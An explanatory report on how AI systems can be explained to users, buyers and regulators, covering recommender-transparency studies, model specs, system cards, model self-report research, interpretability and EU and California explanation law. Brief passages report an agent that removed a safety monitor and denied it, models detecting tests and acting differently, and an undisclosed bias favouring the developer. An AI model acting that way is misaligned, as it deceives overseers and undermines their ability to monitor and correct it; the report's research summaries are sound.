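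They could also build the rules into the app. *Help Me Help the AI* describes VizWiz, a service through which blind people photograph something and ask a remote worker about it. Many of the photographs were blurred, tilted or badly framed, so the developers added prompts about lighting, centring and distance. Such prompts give users the right instruction when they need it, so they don't have to remember any rules.

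### What social media users skip

CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* reports that many participants in an experiment said they often changed their behavior on services such as Spotify and TikTok to influence their recommendations.

In *This is Transparency to Me*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, Luria (2022) asked 30 social media users what they would want a platform to tell them about its recommendation algorithm. They sorted cards with possible topics by importance, sketched a report of their own, and commented on extracts from real privacy policies. Sixteen later returned to discuss four mock-up reports.

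Participants cared most about what information the platform has or infers about them and how it uses this information, what they can and can't change, and what data the platform exchanges with other companies. They had little interest in technical details or in the algorithm's goals, which they thought they already knew (one said "to make money"). One participant said organisations often include technical details "and I skip it".

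The mock-ups produced the same pattern. One began with a bulleted description of how the algorithm chose posts, then offered a tool that let people change facts about themselves and see how their feed would differ. People tended to skip the description and go straight to the tool, which gave them a functional account of the algorithm rather than a structural one. Some thought they would use the tool only once, which Luria considers enough if it is meant to teach people what the algorithm takes into account.

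Such a tool can easily mislead, however. Luria notes that these algorithms are often too complex to link one input directly to one output. The tool might show football posts disappearing when a user deletes "football" from their interests, when the real feed would still include them. A platform should therefore check the tool's answers against the real algorithm, as it would check the fidelity of a surrogate model.

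People preferred a general description accompanied by specific statements with examples, such as "you are seeing this because you follow" a certain brand. Vague promises about improving their experience made them suspicious. They also liked having controls, but some worried about managing dozens of them and suggested a single switch for more privacy and less personalisation. Even for people who can change a system, only so many controls are useful.

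The participants came from an online research platform and considered themselves fairly technical, so they may have been more patient with such material than most users. Luria also describes the project as design research, which looks for promising ideas and doesn't test hypotheses. Still, much like the birdwatchers, participants asked for information they could act on. Platforms already offer some of this, but *Behind the Feed* (2026), which classifies what platforms show users about their feeds, notes that it varies by device, region and account, and that platforms often test several versions of an interface. Two users may therefore see different explanations.

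### When people adapt to the rule

An explanation that helps people predict a system's outputs also helps them get the output they want. This is harmless when the user and the system's owner want the same thing. For example, a birdwatcher who takes a clearer photograph gets a better answer, which the developers also want.

The operator's interests could differ from the factory's. In dry air, a hot oven removes the flag from a new-supplier part, so an operator who earns a bonus for every part that passes could turn up the heat. The factory would benefit if the heat made the parts sounder, but in the previous section's example, half the parts made this way should have failed. The factory would then ship defective parts that had earned the operator a bonus.

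According to Luria, social media companies say they keep their algorithms secret partly because they fear that scammers, spammers and trolls would use a published algorithm to reach more people, and that competitors would copy it. The first fear is reasonable, because the rankings that people predicted best in the feed experiments would also be easy to exploit. For example, someone could buy likes to move a post up a feed ranked by likes.

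But more openness does not always lead to more deception. For *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues ran eight studies of job interviews, including a partial replication outside the laboratory. They thought that telling candidates how an AI would score them might reduce stress but also make deception easier. In the first main experiment, candidates who expected an AI to score them felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively than those who expected a person to. Explaining the AI's scoring process brought stress and deception close to the levels in human-scored interviews.

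The candidates did not need technical detail for this. In the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, one of the researchers says, "I don't really need to know which model they are using", and adds that candidates need to be able to make sense of the process. The result therefore supports explaining in general terms how the scoring works. Assuming the same of a full list of features and weights would be risky, because the list would give a dishonest candidate much more information to exploit.

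Being open with candidates also didn't fix the scoring, so an employer who explains the process well can still hire the wrong person. In the second main experiment, the AI's scores didn't distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour, and human evaluators who saw the scores relied on them and used their own judgement less.

When an assessment's rule is secret, people still adapt to what they imagine it to be. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that people try to seem more analytical and less intuitive when they know an AI will assess them, because they believe AI values this most. The research included 12 studies with 13,342 participants, according to the University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*. If the guess is wrong, the employer gets a distorted picture of the candidates and the candidates gain nothing. Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse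 (2025), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, recommend that employers be open about what the AI evaluates and regularly check whether candidates are all starting to behave alike.

### Predictions that come true because people hear them

People may also change their behaviour without trying to beat the system. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) had 566 people play the borrower in an investment game with small amounts of real money. An investor could keep ten units or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 and could repay any amount, including nothing.

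Before the game, borrowers answered a questionnaire without knowing its purpose, so they couldn't tailor their answers. In some groups, a model used the answers to predict whether each borrower would repay more than ten units, enough to leave the investor better off. The model was right only 63% of the time in tests. Borrowers in these groups decided how much they would repay under each possible prediction before learning which one they had received.

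| What the borrower was responding to | Average repayment |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
| "Will repay more than ten", and the investor knew | 13.45 |
| "Will repay more than ten", and the investor did not know | 13.22 |
| "Will repay ten or less", and the investor knew | 9.13 |
| "Will repay ten or less", and the investor did not know | 10.45 |

Borrowers' repayments moved towards the model's prediction when it was wrong, but correct predictions had no significant effect. Bauer and Gill used a survey question to identify borrowers who tend to return favours. These borrowers repaid an average of 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when the model predicted a low repayment and the investor knew the prediction. Selfish borrowers repaid more than they otherwise would have when the model wrongly predicted that they would be generous.

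Bauer and Gill suggest two causes. A prediction may give people a starting point for judging what others expect of them, and it may also give them an excuse. When an investor handed over the money despite a poor prediction, borrowers thought the investor expected only about six units back, less than half of what they thought investors expected without a prediction. Borrowers formed similar beliefs when the poor prediction came from human experts, but in that case they repaid 12.03 units. They seem to have thought that an investor who ignored an expert was showing more trust.

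The effect makes a model look more accurate than it is. When borrowers and investors both knew the predictions, the model's accuracy was 19.4% higher than in the group that was told no predictions, although the model had not changed. A bank that tells borrowers their scores and then checks how often the scores were right could overestimate its model's accuracy in the same way. It would get a better estimate from borrowers who had not been told their scores.

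The size of the effect may not carry over to real loans, where people sign contracts and can lose their credit rating. Asking each person to respond to both predictions may also have drawn attention to the difference. Because the study disclosed individual scores along with some information about the model, it doesn't show what a global explanation would do alone. A general statement about which facts a model uses may well be safer. But if it is detailed enough for people to work out their own scores, the bank has in effect disclosed those too.

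### Secrecy protects bad rules too

The factory would do better to correct the oven rule than to hide it from its operators. Hiding it could stop them from exploiting it, but the rule would still pass defective parts whenever the oven was hot, and the people most likely to notice could no longer see why. If people can get a better output without improving what the output is supposed to measure, the rule itself is usually weak. One correction would be to send all new-supplier parts for inspection until the factory has more data on them.

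Secrecy can also keep a system's owner from learning about its faults. Doctors caught the asthma rule because they could read it. Luria notes that social media companies have sometimes admitted they don't fully understand the biases in their own algorithms, and that Twitter asked outside researchers and hackers to help find harms its algorithms were causing. Outsiders can't help much with this if they know nothing about how the system works.

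Some details should stay secret. A bank that looks for fraud in payments above a certain amount should not publish the amount, because criminals would stay just below it and defeat a rule that might otherwise work well. But the bank can tell customers that it checks unusually large payments and how to get a blocked payment released. Luria thinks the companies' concerns probably have some merit, but that they could disclose much more than they do now without doing harm.

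A company can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The owner of an inbox needs the list of words and weights to correct its filter. A spammer would also want that list, but the company doesn't have to show it to both. Luria recommends publishing technical details separately for researchers and auditors, but for a different reason, to spare everyone else from reading them.

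## Explaining products built on language models

The factory's model has three yes-or-no inputs and does one task. Suppose the factory also buys an assistant built on a language model, which takes in text and writes text in reply. Inspectors use it to look up procedures, summarise the week's defects and draft letters to suppliers. They may well ask how it decides, but nobody can answer with a small table or a decision tree.

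A table that covers every case doubles in length with each added yes-or-no input. Three inputs need eight rows, and 30 need more than a billion. A language model's inputs include every word of the conversation and every document the product adds to it. A word's importance also varies by task. "Hot" may matter a lot in a question about the oven and hardly at all in a letter about an invoice, so an average importance score for "hot" would describe neither. Fidelity is also hard to define, because two replies can share no sentence and be equally good.

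The older methods still work when a company uses a language model for one repeated decision. People could predict the GPT-4o feed ranker's rankings well from the idea of "writing quality". If the factory used a language model only to mark complaints as urgent or not urgent, it could run 1,000 complaints through the model and fit a small decision tree to the results.

For a general assistant, the question "how does it decide?" breaks up into several questions with different answers. The table adapts the IBM question bank to the factory's assistant. (The questions are invented, not collected from users.)

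| What an inspector might ask | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|
| What is it supposed to do if I've got something wrong? | The developer's statement of intended behaviour |
| Which records can it see, and can it change them? | The product's instructions, data sources and tools |
| How often does it drop a correct answer when I object? | Test results, which developers publish in system cards |
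| What did it go by when it ranked these suppliers? | The model's own account |
| Is that really what it went by? | Research on the model's internal workings |

The question about changing records matters most for agents, assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. It would rarely have come up for most of the products in the IBM study, which left it to a person to act.

### What the developer intends

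OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The latest version, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values. The short definitions in the table follow Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| Value | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
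| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what people want to achieve and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and allow for foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is unsure |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Care | Consider the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work |

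This summary takes a minute to read, but it doesn't help users predict much. The detail behind it is more useful, particularly the "chain of command", which sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request overrides a default rule against abuse. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, because neither users nor developers can override the hard safety rules. Someone who knows which rules are defaults can guess when it's worth rephrasing a request.

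One of OpenAI's criteria for a good Spec is that people can accurately predict what OpenAI's models will do. This is functional understanding, so a researcher could test it the way Popowski and colleagues tested feed algorithms, by having people read the Spec and then predict the model's replies. The choice of cases would matter here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If so, readers could predict the replies in easy cases and still not know what to expect in hard ones.

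Even someone who understood the Spec perfectly would sometimes be wrong about how the model behaves. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it to describe intended behaviour up to three months ahead. It gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, it may accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October update.

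Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the same problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer wants, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A document of this kind therefore describes how the developer wants the model to behave, not how the model works. For example, according to Constantin, OpenAI's Spec includes an instruction to the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This accurately states OpenAI's intention, but the model could still flatter people, and a reader couldn't tell from the Spec whether it does.

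The aim is still relevant to behaviour, because developers train models on it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. Anthropic also found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient on their own, and that teaching a model why some actions are better could be more effective. So a published spec is some evidence of what a model will do, especially if the developer trained the model on the reasons as well as the rules, but only tests can show how strong that evidence is.

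Buyers will soon have more model specs to compare. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish them, with little independent guidance on how to write one. A buyer should at least ask whether the model on sale was trained on the version of the spec the developer is showing.

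### What the product can see and do

OpenAI's Spec covers the model and leaves out much of the product around it, such as memory, custom instructions and monitoring. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently, because the company behind each one writes its own standing instructions (often called a system prompt), connects its own documents and supplies its own tools.

An account of these can be short. For the factory's assistant, it might be:

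> The assistant can search the oven manual and the last 90 days of inspection records. It can't see supplier contracts. It can draft a work order, but only you can send it. It remembers earlier conversations unless you turn this off.

This description is the equivalent of a list of features for a simple model. The product team can write it without research because the team made these choices itself. The sentence about contracts is probably the most valuable, because an inspector who asks whether a contract allows returns will know that the answer didn't come from the contract. As with the medical models that Cai and colleagues studied, it helps to ask what the system does not receive.

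How far a user can trust such an account depends on what enforces each statement. If the software gives the assistant no means of sending a work order, the assistant can't send one, however badly the model behaves. The statement "It answers only from the manual" is less reliable if only an instruction to the model enforces it, because the model also learned a great deal about ovens in training and may draw on that instead. A team should write "can't" only where the software prevents something, and otherwise write "we have told it not to".

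The agent also must not be able to change or disable the software, because a restriction it can switch off is closer to an instruction. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Standing instructions can run to many pages, and most of them are uninteresting. The ones to disclose are those that would change how someone reads an answer, such as an instruction to recommend the company's own products. Users shouldn't assume that the model's developer forbids such instructions. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, but the promise applies to its own products, such as ChatGPT. A user of another company's product needs a similar promise from that company.

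### What tests have found

Developers publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, but these cards are so detailed that an inspector is unlikely to find the relevant result. For example, Lindsey refers readers to Section 6.6.4.10 of the Claude Mythos 5.2 card to show that the model is better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

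A single test is easier to follow. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model gives in to pressure by counting how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They calculated a separate rate for each school or professional subject, and users can act on these rates. If the assistant often gives in about chemistry, an inspector checking a chemical claim would do better to ask for a source than to argue.

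Their results also suggest that, when a buyer reads a card, the results on how well that particular model follows policy are worth looking up. On capability tests, largely the same subjects are hard for different models, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. For agents that have to follow a company's policies, the share was as high as 97%. These are rough estimates that depend on which models are compared. Still, a buyer can probably guess an assistant's difficult subjects from experience with another assistant, but can't guess from other agents where this one will break policy.

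OpenAI has released a set of tests that cover as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples of each, and publishes a chart of how well its models comply with each section. The factory's inspectors would also learn more from an aim paired with a test result than from either alone, as in "We want it to disagree with you when you're wrong, and in our tests it did so in 460 of 500 cases" (an invented result).

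But a small set of tests can't rule out rare failures. By the rule of thumb from the factory's quality checks, 1,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A product that handles a million such requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Anthropic makes the same criticism of fixed sets of handwritten prompts, which cover far fewer requests than real use does. Automated searches for inputs that break a model, by contrast, tend to find odd, specific requests that nobody is likely to send.

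Anthropic's alternative is to search for categories of request, described in ordinary language, for which many of the model's replies violate a principle it should follow. This is close to what the pathologists wanted to know about their assistant. For daily use, a list of ten such categories could be a better global explanation than a hundred pages of scores.

Some influences stay hidden unless a tester thinks to look for them. Qureshi describes how the researcher Owain Evans asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it did not disclose this influence. As with the bail model, anyone who can run the assistant can check for this by changing one fact and comparing the answers. The factory could request the same supplier review twice,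 once with a remark that the manager likes the supplier.

*Don't Ask*, a 2026 paper on what models' answers about themselves measure, cites research showing that models often recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently as a result. A company that buys an assistant should therefore keep checking a sample of real conversations.

### The model's own account

The easiest way to find out how an assistant decides is to ask it. It will answer in seconds, at any length, and in terms the user understands. To test whether these answers are true, researchers have trained models to follow a rule the researchers know and then asked the models to describe it.

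In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could report the tendency with significant accuracy, although the conversation contained no hint of it. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues then tested whether models could report a rule in numerical detail.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave each attribute a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. The character picked the option with the higher score

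$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the attribute's value, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Suppose two flats differ only in light, which Macbeth weights at 60, and noise, which he weights at −40. A bright, noisy flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 54 − 32 = 22. A dimmer, quiet one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26, so Macbeth buys the quiet one.

GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each character, without being given the weights. The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had actually learned. They asked each model to report its weights in separate conversations, so it couldn't work them out from its earlier choices.

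*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen3 models and compared one model at two points in its training. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The last column roughly converts that correlation into how often the report would put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order, assuming bell-shaped data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

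| Model | Correlation | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, after training to describe its weights | 0.74 | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training to describe its weights | 0.75 | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B, earlier in training | 0.25 | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B, later in training | 0.83 | 81% |

Copies of the GPT models that had not learned the preferences gave reports that barely matched the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models weren't just guessing from common sense. The extra training on correct descriptions for half the characters improved the reports for the other half, as well as reports about choices for new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best match observed in people is about 0.80.

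The Qwen results show that good performance is not a reliable sign of self-knowledge. At the earlier point, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, yet it described those preferences poorly. By the later point, the correlation had risen only to 0.92, but the model's description had become accurate without any training in self-description. Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose well, but in that comparison only the largest began to describe its new preferences accurately. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models tended to describe theirs backwards.

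These tests were also unusually easy for the models, which had to rate five named attributes. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict how they will behave in different situations, which is closer to what users want to know. They gave 12 models nine sets of tests, covering behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, and asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviours. The correlation between the predictions and the models' actual behaviour was 0.04. By the same conversion, a user who asked a model which of two situations was riskier would get the right answer about 51% of the time.

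Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well (0.28), and averaging other models' predictions about *themselves* gave 0.35. The newest and largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The models' answers seem to come from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, so they could help a beginner but not a buyer choosing between two products.

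The word "you" did make the answers more flattering. The models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. One model predicted that it would give in to a user's objections 0% of the time, for every subject.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The random weights were unlike anything else the GPT and Qwen models had learned, so an accurate report had to come from the training that taught the models those weights. When asked about ordinary behaviour, a model can give a plausible answer without drawing on anything specific to itself. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that even untrained models' reports are more accurate than chance because the models choose by common sense and then describe common sense. This may also explain some of the match that Plunkett and colleagues found for preferences they had not trained into the models.

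Models' descriptions of their own personalities are no safer to rely on. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of themselves with human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it the most guarded of the nine models the paper examines closely. *Don't Ask* also cites studies in which models' questionnaire answers changed with the order of the options or with a rewording that kept the meaning.

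A product team can still let users ask the assistant about itself if the team gives it the product's documentation to quote. The assistant can then look up the answer to a question such as "Which records can you see?" For a repeated decision, the team can infer how much each factor matters from the assistant's choices, as the researchers did to check the models. If the factory's assistant often ranks suppliers, a few dozen rankings of invented suppliers would probably reveal more about how much price affects its rankings than asking it would.

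### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a language model computes between reading a request and writing a reply. Much of what they can currently explain is about individual answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn those numbers into readable text. One language model writes a description of the numbers at some point in the processing, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible. The idea is that the second model can only do this well if the description contains real information about the numbers. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked important findings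 by other methods.

They used the technique before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without mentioning it. An ordinary transcript would not have shown this. But only people with access to the model's internals can use the technique, and someone has to choose which conversations to examine.

Related tools show which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool that more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Detecting these steps can matter even when a product displays the model's reasoning. According to Lindsey, models increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps, so the displayed reasoning may leave out some of what produced the answer.

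Researchers can sometimes explain a narrow pattern across many of a model's answers. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier *Circuits Updates*, investigated why an older Claude model answered two-choice questions wrongly after the user stated a harmful purpose. They found that an internal signal connected with refusing requests drew the model's attention away from the correct answer, and that suppressing the signal largely restored its accuracy. Their explanation covers only one kind of question in one model.

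A few results explain behaviour more broadly. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity resembling a "misaligned persona" strongly controls this. Strengthening the pattern produced more misbehaviour, and weakening it produced less. This is a global explanation in the full sense, because one internal cause, confirmed by intervention, accounts for behaviour across many tasks. But it covers only one tendency, so it wouldn't help an inspector predict how the assistant will summarise Tuesday's defects.

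Measurements of a model's internals may also help to check its account of itself. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of a model contributed to its choices and to its description of them. In 32 models that described themselves accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 matched models that did not. The researchers could therefore tell the groups apart, on average, from these measurements alone. They call this a proof of concept, and it worked on simple preferences trained into the models for the purpose.

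Researchers are not close to a complete account of how a large language model works, and two leading teams have turned to other goals. Smith, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand these models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey writes that its priorities have shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of particular incidents.

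A buyer who asks for the model's "overall logic" is asking for something the developer doesn't have. The buyer would learn more by asking whether the developer looked for internal signs that the model recognised its safety tests, and how often those signs appeared. The answer fits in one sentence and affects how much weight to give every score in the system card.

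## How much detail the law asks for

A company that buys an AI product can make an explanation a condition of the sale. A customer rejected by a phone company because of an automated score lacks that bargaining power, so lawmakers have given people in that position a right to an explanation. The laws specify little about its length or form. They mostly describe what readers should be able to do with it, and leave courts to decide how much detail that requires.

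### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is the leading ruling on what that phrase means.

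Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company gave no further explanation, and CK went back to court to enforce the decision.

The second court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed:

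- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value; and
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Austrian court had asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if they were sound and complete, CK would still not understand why she had been refused.

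The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. CK therefore must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", so a list of inputs alone is probably not enough. A company also can't avoid explaining a decision by saying that its model is too complicated.

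The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, so it calls for some global explanation as well as a local one. For credit scores, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In a hypothetical example, CK might learn that she would have passed with a different address. She probably wouldn't move to get a phone contract, but she could argue that her address is a bad reason to refuse her one.

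A weakness of this suggestion is that a company can often choose among several true counterfactuals. In the factory, a flagged part made from the new supplier's material in dry air would have passed with either the old supplier's material or a hot oven. A lender could likewise tell the applicant that a higher income would have changed the result and leave out that a different postcode would have too. A list of the data used would at least show the applicant that the lender used the postcode.

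Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores might well have contained.

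### Three other standards

Other laws have different readers in mind and limit detail in different ways.

| Law | Who receives the explanation | What it covers | What limits the detail | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | The general procedure and that person's result | It must be concise and intelligible, and an authority or court rules on secrets | Has applied since 2018 |
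| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Everyone who uses an online platform | How the platform recommends content in general | Only the "main parameters" | Has applied since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | The system in general, with help in reading its outputs | It must be concise and relevant to those organisations | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
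| California's rules on automated decisions | A consumer subject to an important automated decision | The general process beforehand, then the logic and that person's result on request | The business may leave out trade secrets | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Services Act requires the shortest explanation. A platform must set out, in plain language, the criteria that matter most in deciding what it recommends, and the reasons for their relative importance. This is close to what users wanted in the study by Liao and colleagues, where they often asked only about the top features. Leaving out the minor criteria also gives spammers less to exploit. But the platform has to publish the explanation in its terms and conditions, where few people will look for it. The Act makes controls easier to find, which suits users like Luria's participants, who skipped descriptions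 of the algorithm and went straight to the controls. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranking appears.

The AI Act's instructions are for a "deployer", an organisation such as a bank or hospital that uses a system someone else may have built. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Those adjectives pull against each other, as they did in the experiments on soundness and completeness. The Act eases the conflict by asking only for information that is relevant to deployers, and then lists what the instructions must contain at a minimum. The list includes:

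- the system's purpose;
- its tested accuracy and what could reduce it;
- known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- measures for human oversight; and
- the maintenance it needs, including software updates.

Nearly all of this information is global, but hardly any of it describes how the model turns inputs into outputs. It resembles what the pathologists wanted to know about their AI assistant. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, which reproduces the Act's statement of its aims, says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works and "comprehend its strengths and limitations". However, the provider has to supply some of the most useful items, namely results for particular groups of people and a description of the training data, only "when appropriate". A hospital that needs either should ask for it in the contract.

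The factory would probably have to rely entirely on its contract. Being a safety component is one way an AI system can count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that quality control unrelated to safety doesn't make a system a safety component. The GDPR and California's rules wouldn't help the manager either, because they protect people and the model judges parts.

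The July regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In 2029, a bank could therefore still be using a credit model that came without these instructions.

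The AI Act gives the people affected a separate right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's "main elements". This is mainly a local explanation. It can help someone whom a bank employee turned down after looking at an AI score. The GDPR's right may not cover that case because a person made the final decision. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but it delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before December 2027.

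### California's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. But businesses don't have to follow the part on automated decisions until a year later, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). That part covers decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The agency dropped insurance and criminal justice from an earlier version to make the rules simpler to introduce.

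The agency explains the final wording in a draft of its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). Consumers get an explanation in two stages. Before using the technology, a business must tell them what it is for, how it works, and how the business would make the decision if they opted out. This global explanation comes when people can still act on it. Those who ask for more can then learn about the system's logic and the outcome in their own case. *Navigating new ADMT requirements in the CCPA regulations*, a guide by the consultancy Red Clover Advisors, gives "the parameters affecting its output" as an example of what to say about the logic.

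This is another example of progressive disclosure, and many people will never ask for the second stage. The agency also removed a proposed duty to tell people about this right once a decision had gone against them, which is when they would be most likely to use it.

California gives businesses more room to keep secrets than the EU's highest court does. A business may leave trade secrets out of both stages, along with some information about security, fraud prevention and safety. It doesn't have to show them to a regulator or court first, so it makes the initial judgement about what counts as a secret.

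The rules also give employers a reason to explain systems to their own staff. They apply when a business uses a system's output without human involvement, and a person who just approves every score doesn't count as involved. To count, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A bank that wants to stay outside the rules therefore needs loan officers who understand what the score means, and a good global explanation could help teach them.

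### What legal experts thought of the charts

Engineers who have to comply with such laws might use the standard explanation methods. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether these methods were good enough. They invented a bank that used a random forest to predict each applicant's risk and refused anyone whose score was too high. The experts took the role of the bank's legal adviser and judged explanations intended for an average customer. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

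State and colleagues chose the explanations using a table developed from the IBM interviews, and tried to cover as many kinds of user question as possible. Some explanations were feature-importance charts based on SHAP values. Others gave the rule behind a decision or showed what would have changed it.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They also saw problems with how well customers could use them to exercise their legal rights. A global importance chart would be poorly suited to that purpose. It might show that credit history matters most across all applicants, but a customer who wants to contest a refusal needs to know whether credit history counted against her and whether the bank's record of it was accurate.

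State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods they tested complied with the GDPR, including explanations of the kind that the Court of Justice later suggested. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended largely on whether it helped people exercise their rights. No bank customers took part, so experts spoke for users, as in the IBM study. The researchers also assumed that the bank would explain its model truthfully, though they recognised that its interests might conflict with the customer's.

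### Why institutions need the global picture

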